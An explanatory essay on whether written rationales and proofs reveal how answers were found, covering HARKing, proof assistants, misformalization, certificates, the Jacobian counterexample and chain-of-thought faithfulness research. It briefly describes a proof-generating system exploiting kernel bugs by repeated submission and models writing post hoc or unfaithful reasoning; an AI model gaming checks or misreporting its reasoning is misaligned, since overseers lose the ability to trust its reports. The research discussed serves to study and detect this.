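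Patrick Maher's thought experiment makes a good case for Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 flips before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory about the same flips, but most of us would trust the predictor far more about the last one. Maher explains this by the predictor's method. Someone guessing at random would get 99 flips right with probability (1/2)^99, so the predictor much more likely has a reliable method, even if such methods are rare. The person who recited the results would have matched them with or without a reliable method.

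Ronald Giere drew a general rule from this sort of reasoning. He argued that data used to build a theory can't support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Deborah Mayo offers a counterexample. If you average the test scores of every student in a class and hypothesize that the result is the class average, the scores used to build the hypothesis also establish it beyond reasonable doubt. Mayo argues that Giere conflated two claims, that the hypothesis would have fitted whatever the scores were and that it would have fitted whether or not it was true. Only the first claim holds here. The scores support the hypothesis because a false one would probably have failed. Mayo calls this a severe test, which amounts to a low false pass rate.

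Marc Lange altered Maher's example so that the first 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who watched the flips then seems about as trustworthy as the predictor, because anyone can see the pattern and judge the theory by it. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the order in which theory and evidence arrive ever matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks instead whether the data were needed to construct the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands a sodium lamp produces. The wave theory with that wavelength then fits the bands, but the fit supports this version of the theory only if there are independent grounds for thinking that light is a wave.

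On this view, the order of events is at most a symptom of something else. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober identify one such thing as overfitting. Real data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit the errors along with the pattern, which makes its predictions worse. One standard score penalises this by subtracting the number of parameters from a measure of fit:

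score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

Anyone who can calculate this for two rival theories doesn't need to ask which one predicted the data. But someone who doesn't know what the theories are or how they were built can treat successful prediction as evidence against overfitting.

Roger White replies that even scientists who know all the available evidence can't be sure how reliably they weigh it, so they can still learn something from a successful prediction. This seems right, and it suggests that better checking can reduce the value of knowing a theory's history but not quite eliminate it.

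### HARKing

Scientists sometimes present a hypothesis that their results suggested as if they had held it all along. In *HARKing* (1998), the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice "hypothesizing after the results are known" and gave survey evidence that some forms are common and widely seen as inappropriate. Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field* that such a scientist seems to be claiming more support than she has, but that this impression makes sense only if a hypothesis gets less support from fitting results already known than from predicting them.

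The usual argument against HARKing is statistical. The psychologist Mark Rubin gives the example of a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If none of the hypotheses is true, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to succeed, the same as for 20 attempts in the table above. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers will think the risk was 5 percent.

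Aydin Mohseni, in a paper also called *HARKing*, quotes this example but argues that it doesn't show that the published hypothesis is less trustworthy. Suppose all the hypotheses are equally likely to be true before any testing. One researcher picks a hypothesis and then tests it, while another looks at the data and picks at random from the hypotheses that succeeded. Both researchers will have the same proportion of false results among their positive findings.

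This is consistent with the calculation for 50 private attempts, because those attempts all defended one answer. In Mohseni's model, each hypothesis gets a single test of its own, and the failure of one has no bearing on another. A researcher who HARKs has something to publish more often, and so publishes more false findings in total, along with more true ones.

According to Mohseni, HARKing becomes a problem when hypotheses chosen after seeing the data are less plausible to begin with. Suppose hypotheses chosen in advance are right half the time, those suggested by the data are right one time in ten, and the test has our usual ratio of 18. A positive result then raises their probabilities to 0.95 and 0.67 respectively, so a reader who doesn't know about the HARKing will assign 0.95 to a hypothesis when the correct probability is 0.67. If the data instead tend to suggest more plausible hypotheses,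 HARKing makes published findings more reliable.

In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) thinks readers can judge for themselves how plausible a hypothesis is. In Rubin's example, a researcher finds that students who eat an apple a day are in a better mood, and only then discovers published theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples are rich in it. Readers can assess the argument from vitamin C without using the new result, and then let the result raise their confidence, regardless of when they believe the researcher thought of the argument. Kerr had considered a similar approach and worried that once you know the outcome, it is very hard to judge how plausible something would have seemed beforehand. Rubin answers that such a bias may affect researchers' private beliefs, but readers can inspect the reasons they publish.

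This reply depends on how well readers can tell good arguments from bad ones. If the researcher could have argued just as convincingly that apples make students gloomy, then an argument would have passed inspection whichever result was true, and the success of the vitamin C argument is only weak evidence for its conclusion. Rubin accepts that researchers can fit a theory to almost any result, but expects readers to notice when the theory is poor. This assumes that readers have a low false pass rate, meaning they rarely accept an argument for a wrong answer.

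Rubin makes a stronger point in distinguishing when a researcher thought of a hypothesis from how many tests it faced. A researcher might conceal that a hypothesis came late, yet disclose that it had two chances to succeed and halve the accepted risk of a false positive on each test from 5 to 2.5 percent. By the calculation above, the number of tests, which this researcher disclosed, matters more than the date.

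### Generation and selection

Arguments about timing often overlook that a rationale can arrive between *generation*, which produces a candidate answer, and *selection*, the decision whether to keep or publish it. For example, a mathematician might guess a formula and then look for a derivation, intending to drop the formula if none turns up. If the mathematician finds one, the derivation is why they kept the formula, though not how they found it. The same is true of a judge's written opinion if the judge would have changed the ruling had no defensible opinion been possible.

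The pupil who copied a result and then derived it may be different. If the pupil would have handed in the copied answer anyway, the derivation played no part in selecting it. The signs on box B played no part in selecting the clever arguer's conclusion either, because the arguer had already committed to it in ink. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that some procedure must have picked the conclusion, whether physics or a Ouija board, and that we should ask how good that procedure is. It also raises the possibility of a *candidate* bottom line, where someone explores the arguments for a conclusion before committing to it. A rationale found at that stage isn't post hoc in the sense used here, because the answer wasn't yet fixed.

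Eric Barnes takes a similar approach in the debate about prediction. He argues that we should ask on what evidence a scientist endorsed a theory, and that how the scientist came to construct it is irrelevant. This preserves Reichenbach's separation of discovery from justification, while allowing that the history of an endorsement can matter.

One could test whether a rationale played this selecting role by planting an error in it and seeing whether its author withdraws the answer. Withdrawal is less likely when the author can try many rationales. Suppose the speaker with 50 attempts succeeds on the first. If that attempt had failed, the speaker would have had 49 more, enough to find another passing rationale 92 percent of the time even for a wrong answer. The speaker therefore kept the answer because *some* rationale passed, and this particular one made little difference.

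How much selection helps depends on both the checker and the source of the candidates. Suppose one in a thousand of someone's guesses is right, and they try once to justify each guess and drop it if they fail. If 5 percent of wrong guesses pass the check, fewer than 2 percent of the answers they keep will be right. If one in a million wrong guesses passes, 99.9 percent of the answers they keep will be right.

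## What does a machine-checked proof tell us about how the result was found?

*Proof assistants* such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs much as they would write computer code. They include a formal proof checker, which almost never passes an invalid proof. The checker works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a pass is almost no evidence of how the proof was found.

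### The kernel

Suppose a Lean file contains a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof writes the numbers as 2k and 2l, then rewrites their sum, 2k + 2l, as 2(k + l), which is even. A small program inside Lean called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If the proof equated 2k + 2l with 2(k + l + 1), the kernel would reject it.

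Proofs spelled out in this much detail are too long to write by hand, so Lean has programs called tactics that search for the steps. As Lean's reference manual explains, every tactic has to produce a proof for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic doesn't make Lean accept an invalid proof. The same goes for any other source of proofs, including a language model.

Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) discovered by accident how little a machine check depends on a proof's origins, as described in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*. ChatGPT drafted a proof for them, and Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, turned the draft into a file that Lean accepted. The argument assigns each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half of an interval, and works only if no two numbers share a pair. Usually, a number *a* can be given two consecutive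 multiples, *u* and *u* + *a*. Their difference is *a*, so different numbers get different pairs. One special case needs another rule, and after Lean had accepted the proof, the mathematicians noticed that ChatGPT's rule for this case could give two numbers the same pair.

The Lean file had to be translated back into ordinary mathematics to reveal that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule in ChatGPT's draft with one that works. Anyone who had taken the draft for a readable version of the file would have learned an incorrect proof of a true theorem.

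Some researchers now choose to leave proofs unread. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the 6,657-line core of xv6, a small operating system. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and was written with extensive help from AI agents. The researchers don't have to inspect the proofs because Rocq, a proof assistant, checks them, and they consider this a benefit of using agents.

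### What the kernel can't check

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The worst bugs let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls these soundness bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that a malicious file could have exploited. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against AI-generated proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report that Lean accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and that an independently written checker also missed the error.

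An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by chance. A system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might, because it can keep submitting files until one is accepted. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking both with several independently written kernels, so that a false proof has to get past all of them.

A far more common problem is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Lean can't detect this because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, because natural numbers don't go below zero. Someone who forgets this might write "(a − b) + b = a", which is false when b is larger than a. Other oversights make a hard problem trivial, so a prover can solve it without addressing the intended question.

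*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of research problems stated in Lean, calls such a mismatch a *misformalization*. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. Browning and colleagues formalized the main theorems of 50 Annals papers by hand and reviewed every one in depth. They then had AI models audit the results, which revealed mistakes in their versions of 11 of the theorems.

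In seven other papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as printed. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0. Human readers of the journal would have excluded that case without thinking about it.

AI-written formal statements vary widely in how well they keep the meaning of the original. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system that translates whole research papers, reviewers judged that 473 of 494 proved statements kept the original meaning. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that about 43 percent of its proved statements did, but that estimate comes from one person's audit of 45 examples. Nearly a quarter of that paper's proved statements asserted only that something equals itself.

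Anyone who wants to know whether the original claim is true should therefore worry more about the formal statement than about the kernel, and the same applies to legal texts translated into logic. The statement is much shorter than the proof, but a reader also has to check the definitions it relies on. Sometimes the original claim is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a problem before anyone was sure which version Erdős had intended. Participants in an online forum then settled on a version, and AI solved that one too.

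### A certificate for one answer

Some ordinary programs, which computer scientists call *certifying algorithms*, also return evidence that a user can check. For example, one program takes a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and reports whether you can colour every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The program returns such a colouring if one exists, and otherwise returns an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of points.

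Suppose the program answers no and returns the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. To check this, we look up the five lines in the graph and count the points. If A is red, B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red. But a line joins E to A, which is also red. Starting with blue fails in the same way, so no valid colouring exists. We now know that the program's answer for this graph is right, without having looked at the program.

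The program might have found the loop by a systematic search, or it might be broken, answering no to every graph and always printing A–B–C–D–E–A. The certificate is equally valid either way, because the loop exists in this graph. On the next graph, the broken program might print a loop that doesn't exist, and the check would fail. A user who checks one certificate and then trusts the broken program will soon accept a wrong answer, which checking every certificate would prevent.

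Software engineers face the same choice with compilers, the programs that translate people's code into machine instructions. One method, *translation validation*, checks after each run that the instructions do what the source code specifies, without verifying the compiler itself. A successful check covers only that translation. The other method is to prove the compiler itself correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler. Their proof, which Rocq checks, shows that whenever CompCert produces a translation, the result behaves as the source program allows.

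The proof about CompCert took years, and any change to the compiler requires revising the proof. Validation works even for a compiler whose source code is private. One can also combine the two methods by proving the *checker* correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for small programs that users load into the core of the Linux operating system, some of which come with a certificate of safety. A proof checked in Lean shows that Keel's certificate checker is sound, so any certificate it accepts can be trusted, whatever its source.

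A language model that writes Lean proofs is like the unverified compiler, in that the kernel checks each proof but nobody has proved a theorem about the model. Its past record is evidence about its future proofs only if we also know about its failures. By October 2026, people using AI systems had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues had stated. Submitters could make any number of attempts with any amount of human help, so the list shows that 40 proofs are correct but gives little evidence of how often the systems fail.

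### Conviction without a reason, and a record without one

An odd cycle explains why a graph can't be coloured with two colours, but a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without conveying anything about why. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known one for colouring a graph with three colours, a problem with no known fast general method.

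The prover has a colouring and wants to keep it secret. She randomly swaps the three colours and covers every point. The verifier picks one line, and the prover uncovers the two points at its ends, which have different colours. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time. If the prover had no valid colouring, at least one line would have an invalid pair, and in a graph with 100 lines the verifier would have at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a line each round. The chance that a cheating prover goes undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

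In each round, the verifier sees two different colours in random order, which he could have written down himself. So he learns nothing about the colouring except that it exists. Unlike the juror who had followed the lawyer's argument, he can't use his notes to convince someone else, because he could have made them up. The prover may have worked out the colouring herself or bought it from somebody.

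A *cryptographic proof of execution* does concern what produced an answer. It convinces a verifier that a particular program, given a particular input, returned a particular output, without the verifier having to rerun the program. In one common design, the prover records the machine's state after every step as a row in a table. Each row must follow from the previous one by the program's rules, which the designers express as equations between polynomials. The verifier then tests the equations at a few random points, which suffices because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. The scheme works only if the equations capture the rules correctly, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) proves in Lean that the equations of one such system do.

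A proof of execution for Claude's sum would establish that this network, given the question about 36 + 59, wrote the explanation about carrying the 1, and that nobody had tampered with the text. It would also establish every number the network computed on the way, but not whether those numbers amount to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace features to answer that question.

A proof of execution also would not show that the program reasoned well. A program could draw a tarot card with a random number generator, print "innocent" or "guilty" depending on the card, and still have a valid proof of execution.

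### Running an explanation

Yang (2026) worries that chains of thought are often post hoc, and in *TRUE* proposes treating a language model's explanation as a runnable procedure. The model must write its explanation as a list of operations, without the intermediate results or the final answer. A second system, the "blind executor", receives only this list, not the original problem. Its language model interprets the steps, and ordinary software, such as a calculator, carries them out. If the executor reaches the correct answer, Yang calls the explanation trustworthy.

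Yang tested this on 200 problems from each of six collections. For school arithmetic problems that the original model had answered correctly, the executor also reached the right answer 98.1 percent of the time, averaged over four ways of prompting the model. The figure was 95.4 percent for harder mathematics and 38.5 percent for questions that require combining facts from several documents. Yang attributes the lower figure to the need to look up facts that the steps can't contain.

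This is a useful test of whether an explanation is complete. An explanation that is vague or relies on something the model left out will tend to fail. But Claude's account of carrying would pass, even though Claude got 95 in another way.

The test can also go wrong in the opposite direction. The pupil who thought that 6 + 9 was 14 would give the same list as everybody else if asked only for the operations, and an executor with a calculator would run it and get 95, correcting the mistake that produced the pupil's answer. Yang's executor got the right answer from the explanation of a wrong answer between 1 and 10 percent of the time on average, depending on the collection.

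Yang also changes the details of a problem and checks how often each step still runs. This gives a better idea of how widely the method applies, but it tests only the written method.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had found it with the AI model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close together to different places. The conjecture was that the map then sends *all* points to different places, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

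Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog What's new, gives the map in three lines. Its third output, for instance, is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For example, the third output at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle within a day or so.

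Like the odd cycle, the map is a certificate that settles the matter however it was found. But Tao points out that for a typical map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would all have to vanish, which is far more conditions than the map has coefficients to adjust. Brute force was therefore very unlikely to find it, and Tao says that, presented this way, the construction looks like "a massive miracle".

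Other mathematicians soon explained most of what had seemed miraculous about the result. Tao's version of their explanation starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. If the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, a small change can't swap one factor for another, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The map must then be cut down to three dimensions so that its domain is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies by calculation that this can be done, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

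Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how anyone could have found the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, which factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs factors in this way. So any polynomial map that has this as one of its outputs, and whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, must be a counterexample. Van den Essen then looks for the other two outputs, making the simplest choice at every stage, and solves the resulting equations. The result is Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

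The route is attractive and every step is elementary, but van den Essen already knew the answer when taking it. The starting polynomial was suggested by a former student's remark that one output of Alpöge's map factors. Somebody without that hint would have had many simple starting points and no way of knowing which would work. The route would be a post hoc account of how the model found the map, and van den Essen doesn't present it as an account of the discovery.

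In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the anonymous forum user SonOfLilit did something similar with the model itself. SonOfLilit showed one copy of Claude Fable the counterexample and had it write hints for a second copy that hadn't seen it. If the second copy went wrong, the first rewrote the hints, until the second found the counterexample. SonOfLilit did this because nobody had published the model's original chain of thought.

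### Is a correct proof enough?

Alpöge credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

William Thurston made the classic case for telling the story behind a proof in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He held that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. Early in his career he had proved a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He came to think he had given them theorems when they wanted a way of thinking. He also thought the controversy in the 1970s over the computer-assisted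 proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that a proof no human can read does not function as a proof. For them, a machine's verdict carries a single bit of information, verified or not. They were responding to OpenAI's October 2026 release, which by their count contained 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems, 162 of them checked in Lean. They fear that such releases will use up the attention mathematicians need for reading anything.

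*LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that when AI has discovered a proof, the formal version rather than the prose guarantees that the argument is correct. The mathematician Will Sawin told Gizmodo that, by one common standard, a proof in English is valid only if it explains why a formal proof exists, though others think informal proofs contain something that formal ones don't capture.

A faithful statement and a sound kernel are enough to establish that a theorem is true, so DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about readability doesn't bear on that question. The Jacobian counterexample also weakens their complaint as a claim about usefulness, because it came with no explanation and still gave mathematicians reason to stop trying to prove the conjecture in three dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that another mathematician had an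 infinite family of counterexamples a day later, and that a geometric explanation followed within the week. But that certificate was three lines long. Nobody is likely to do the same for 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and Thurston's worry seems right in that case.

Understanding why a theorem is true is also different from knowing how somebody found it, as an earlier case from 2026 shows. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published a proof and what it called an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought. According to Smithsonian magazine, both were rewritten, and the company didn't release the model's original output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the chain of thought was public and anyone could look at it. Quanta adds that two human experts produced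 the published summary with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model.

The rewriting did mathematics no harm and probably helped. Sawin used the same approach to find an even better construction, and with colleagues used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems. They needed a readable account of the ideas, regardless of the order in which the model had found them or how many dead ends it had reached first.

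Anyone trying to predict what the model could solve next, or to learn from the summary how it reasons, would want to know about the dead ends. An edited summary can leave them out and add connections that were never there without making the proof any less correct. The raw text would be better evidence of how the model found the proof, though a model can write steps that its answer doesn't depend on.

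## How can one test whether written reasoning steps produced a model's answer?

A language model that writes out its reasoning first may still get its answer directly from the question, since each new word can depend on all the preceding text. Researchers test for this by editing a written step and checking whether the answer changes to match. They also replace the model's activations at a step while keeping its words the same, or search the activations for an answer that was present before the reasoning began.

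### Editing the text

Editing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). One question in the paper said that 30 percent of a population own a TV and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four TVs, and asked what share of the population have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed 24 percent to 20 percent in its working and let it continue. It calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, so it hadn't ignored its working.

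Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and asked the model for an answer. On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10 percent of the time. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, perhaps because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning first. They cautioned that they had no independent view of the model's real process to compare these results with.

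An edit can also weaken an answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt a step, cut off the steps after it, and measure how much confidence the model loses. Let L be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one. Their score is

100 × (L_clean − L_corrupted) / |L_clean|,

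which is 100 if the corruption wipes out the margin, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if the model becomes more confident. On a set of logic problems, the model Llama 3.1 averaged 84. Gemma 2 averaged −52.5 while getting 99 percent of the problems right, so its written reasoning seems, if anything, to have got in the way. Across the models and tasks they tried, steps in roughly the last quarter of the chain added little or nothing.

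Deleting the reasoning altogether is a cruder test, because it removes the usual format along with the content and so can overstate how much the decision depended on the content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Without any reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. The paper also compared the first half of the real reasoning with neutral filler. The real text moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning, but only modestly.

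The largest recent study of this kind plants a whole flawed argument instead of a single error. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, put such an argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They call the result faithful if it meets two conditions:

- *Stance consistency*: the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the text openly says why it changed. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
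- *Causal influence*: the planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer, or both.

The researchers count only cases where the planted argument opposes the conclusion the model reached by itself. Across twelve open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7 percent of results failed. Pass rates were lowest on code (24 percent) and mathematics (28 percent) and highest on legal questions (70 percent). Accuracy did not predict faithfulness after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

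That doesn't mean that half of the models' reasoning had no effect on their answers. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, and many of these were "silent corrections", in which the model gave the right answer without explaining why it had departed from the reasoning before it. Consistency concerns whether a rationale supports the answer, and a model can fail that condition even if the planted argument did influence it. Oddly, the definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the planted flaw and returns to its original conclusion, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed and it therefore shows no causal influence.

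The study's most worrying result is that two families of models scored lower after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers, than after learning only from examples. One fell from 60 to 46 percent and the other from 61 to 51. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the rewards don't depend on whether the reasoning is coherent. That may be right, but training for correct answers may also have made the models better at resisting bad arguments, which would lower their scores too.

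### Patching the activations at a step

Editing a reasoning step changes text that the model can read at every later point, whereas patching leaves the text unchanged. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) patches models layer by layer and finds cases in which a model writes plausible reasoning but hardly relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, object that earlier work of this kind measured only how much a patch damaged the model's performance. Such damage shows that something at the patched position mattered, but not that the step's stated content influenced the answer. They therefore designed each patch to produce one specific new answer.

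The test problems are chains of lookups among invented names. Suppose the prompt says that Blick's friend is Torvo, Torvo's boss is Sarn, and Melk's boss is Fipe, and asks for the boss of Blick's friend. The model writes "Step 1: Torvo", then "Step 2: Sarn", and answers Sarn. The experimenter also runs a version of the prompt in which Blick's friend is Melk, and saves the activations where the model writes "Melk". The experimenter then reruns the original problem with those activations in place of the ones at "Torvo". If the answer depends on what the model stated in step 1, it should now be Fipe. A model that works from the prompt alone will still answer Sarn, because the prompt hasn't changed.

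Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 50 problems for each length from two to six lookups and used only those that the model had solved in the right format. They report these results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters:

| What they changed | Answers that became the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Words of a stated step | 88.2% |
| Activations at the relevant fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Activations at a stated step | 76.9% |
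| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |

The 83 percent serves as a ceiling because the model had to use that fact to solve the problem, so the other 17 percent are presumably failures of the method. Patching a stated step came close to that rate, which is good evidence that the answer depended on the content of most of the steps. The patches worked in the early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20 of 36, apparently because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the step.

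The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 68 percent on problems with two lookups to 30 percent on those with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75 and 79 percent. These figures cover only problems that the models had solved, so the small model reached right answers even when most of its steps failed the test. Text editing gave the small model scores 9 to 19 points higher.

When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests item by item on the larger model, 111 answers switched only after a text edit and 14 only after a patch. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for problems with two lookups and 7 points for those with six. They conclude that text editing overstates causal faithfulness and that we should treat its scores as upper bounds.

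Some of the gap may instead exist because patching is a weaker intervention. Text editing scored above the patching ceiling, which is how often patches succeeded at a fact the model needed. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original name in the layers below, so the rest of the network receives conflicting information. The researchers acknowledge that the two tests differ in the information available to the model, and that mathematics or code might give different results from lookups among invented names.

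### Looking for an answer before the reasoning

If the model has settled on its answer before writing any steps, it should be possible to read that answer from its activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tries this on five small models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism. The researchers took the activations at the last point before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages,

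w = mean(yes) − mean(no),

is a direction in the space of activations. To predict a new answer, they measured how closely the activation before the reasoning lined up with w.

They scored these predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For anachronisms and judgements of social behaviour, the scores were above 0.98 for every model. For logical deduction, where written reasoning usually improved accuracy, they ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

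An answer can be predictable before the model has committed to it. If a question mentions an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the answer is easy to predict, but the model might still need to write about the iPhone before it answers. The researchers therefore also *steered* the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every position after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction.

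One model correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it invented a premise to fit the opposite answer, writing that Messi is a basketball player and calling the sentence plausible. Another steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, as the question had said, but then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest, so its answer changed without any support from its reasoning. However, the steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have partly influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. Stopping the steering just before the answer would have separated this direct effect from any effect through the reasoning, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

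They also found that the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but that misleading reasoning could still change those answers. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20 percent of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning about anachronisms, the answer changed between 52 and 78 percent of the time. So if editing the text changes the answer, this shows that the written steps can determine the answer, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

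These five models had no special training in lengthy reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with such training, early activations predicted the answer much less accurately, except for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. The researchers suspect that such models compute more of the answer as they write the steps.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, find that this depends on the question. They tracked three things as two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned: what a trained decoder could predict from the activations, what the model answered if made to stop there, and whether another language model could find a conclusion in the text so far. On general knowledge questions, the decoder and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the text showed any conclusion. On hard graduate-level science questions,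 all three measures began near chance and improved gradually. They rose together in DeepSeek-R1 and less closely in GPT-OSS-120B.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The decoder gave the eventual answer over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the decoder first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2, then switched around the point where the model wrote about the difference between the versions. Such reconsiderations and changes of course were about twice as common per step in responses where the decoder hadn't been confident throughout.

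The forced answers are more direct evidence of what the model could do without the rest of its reasoning. If it gives the same answer when made to stop early, the later steps weren't necessary, though they may still have helped produce the answer when the model wasn't interrupted.

### When the test changes the route

All these experiments use a disturbed run of the model to find out about an undisturbed one. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, show how this can go wrong, using sums of two three-digit numbers in GPT-OSS-20B. To add 111 and 435, the model writes a chain like this:

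111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The researchers changed one number and checked what the model wrote next. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that adds the numbers on the page should write 641. Averaged over the steps, the model gave the result implied by the edit 39.3 percent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered figure about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

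On the usual interpretation, most of these steps were post hoc. Kang and colleagues then let the model continue after an edit and classified 60 of the results by hand. In 73 percent, the model openly corrected the error, usually with a "Wait". In 3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 10 percent, it added a step that compensated for the error, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13 percent, it reasoned to the wrong sum but then gave the right one.

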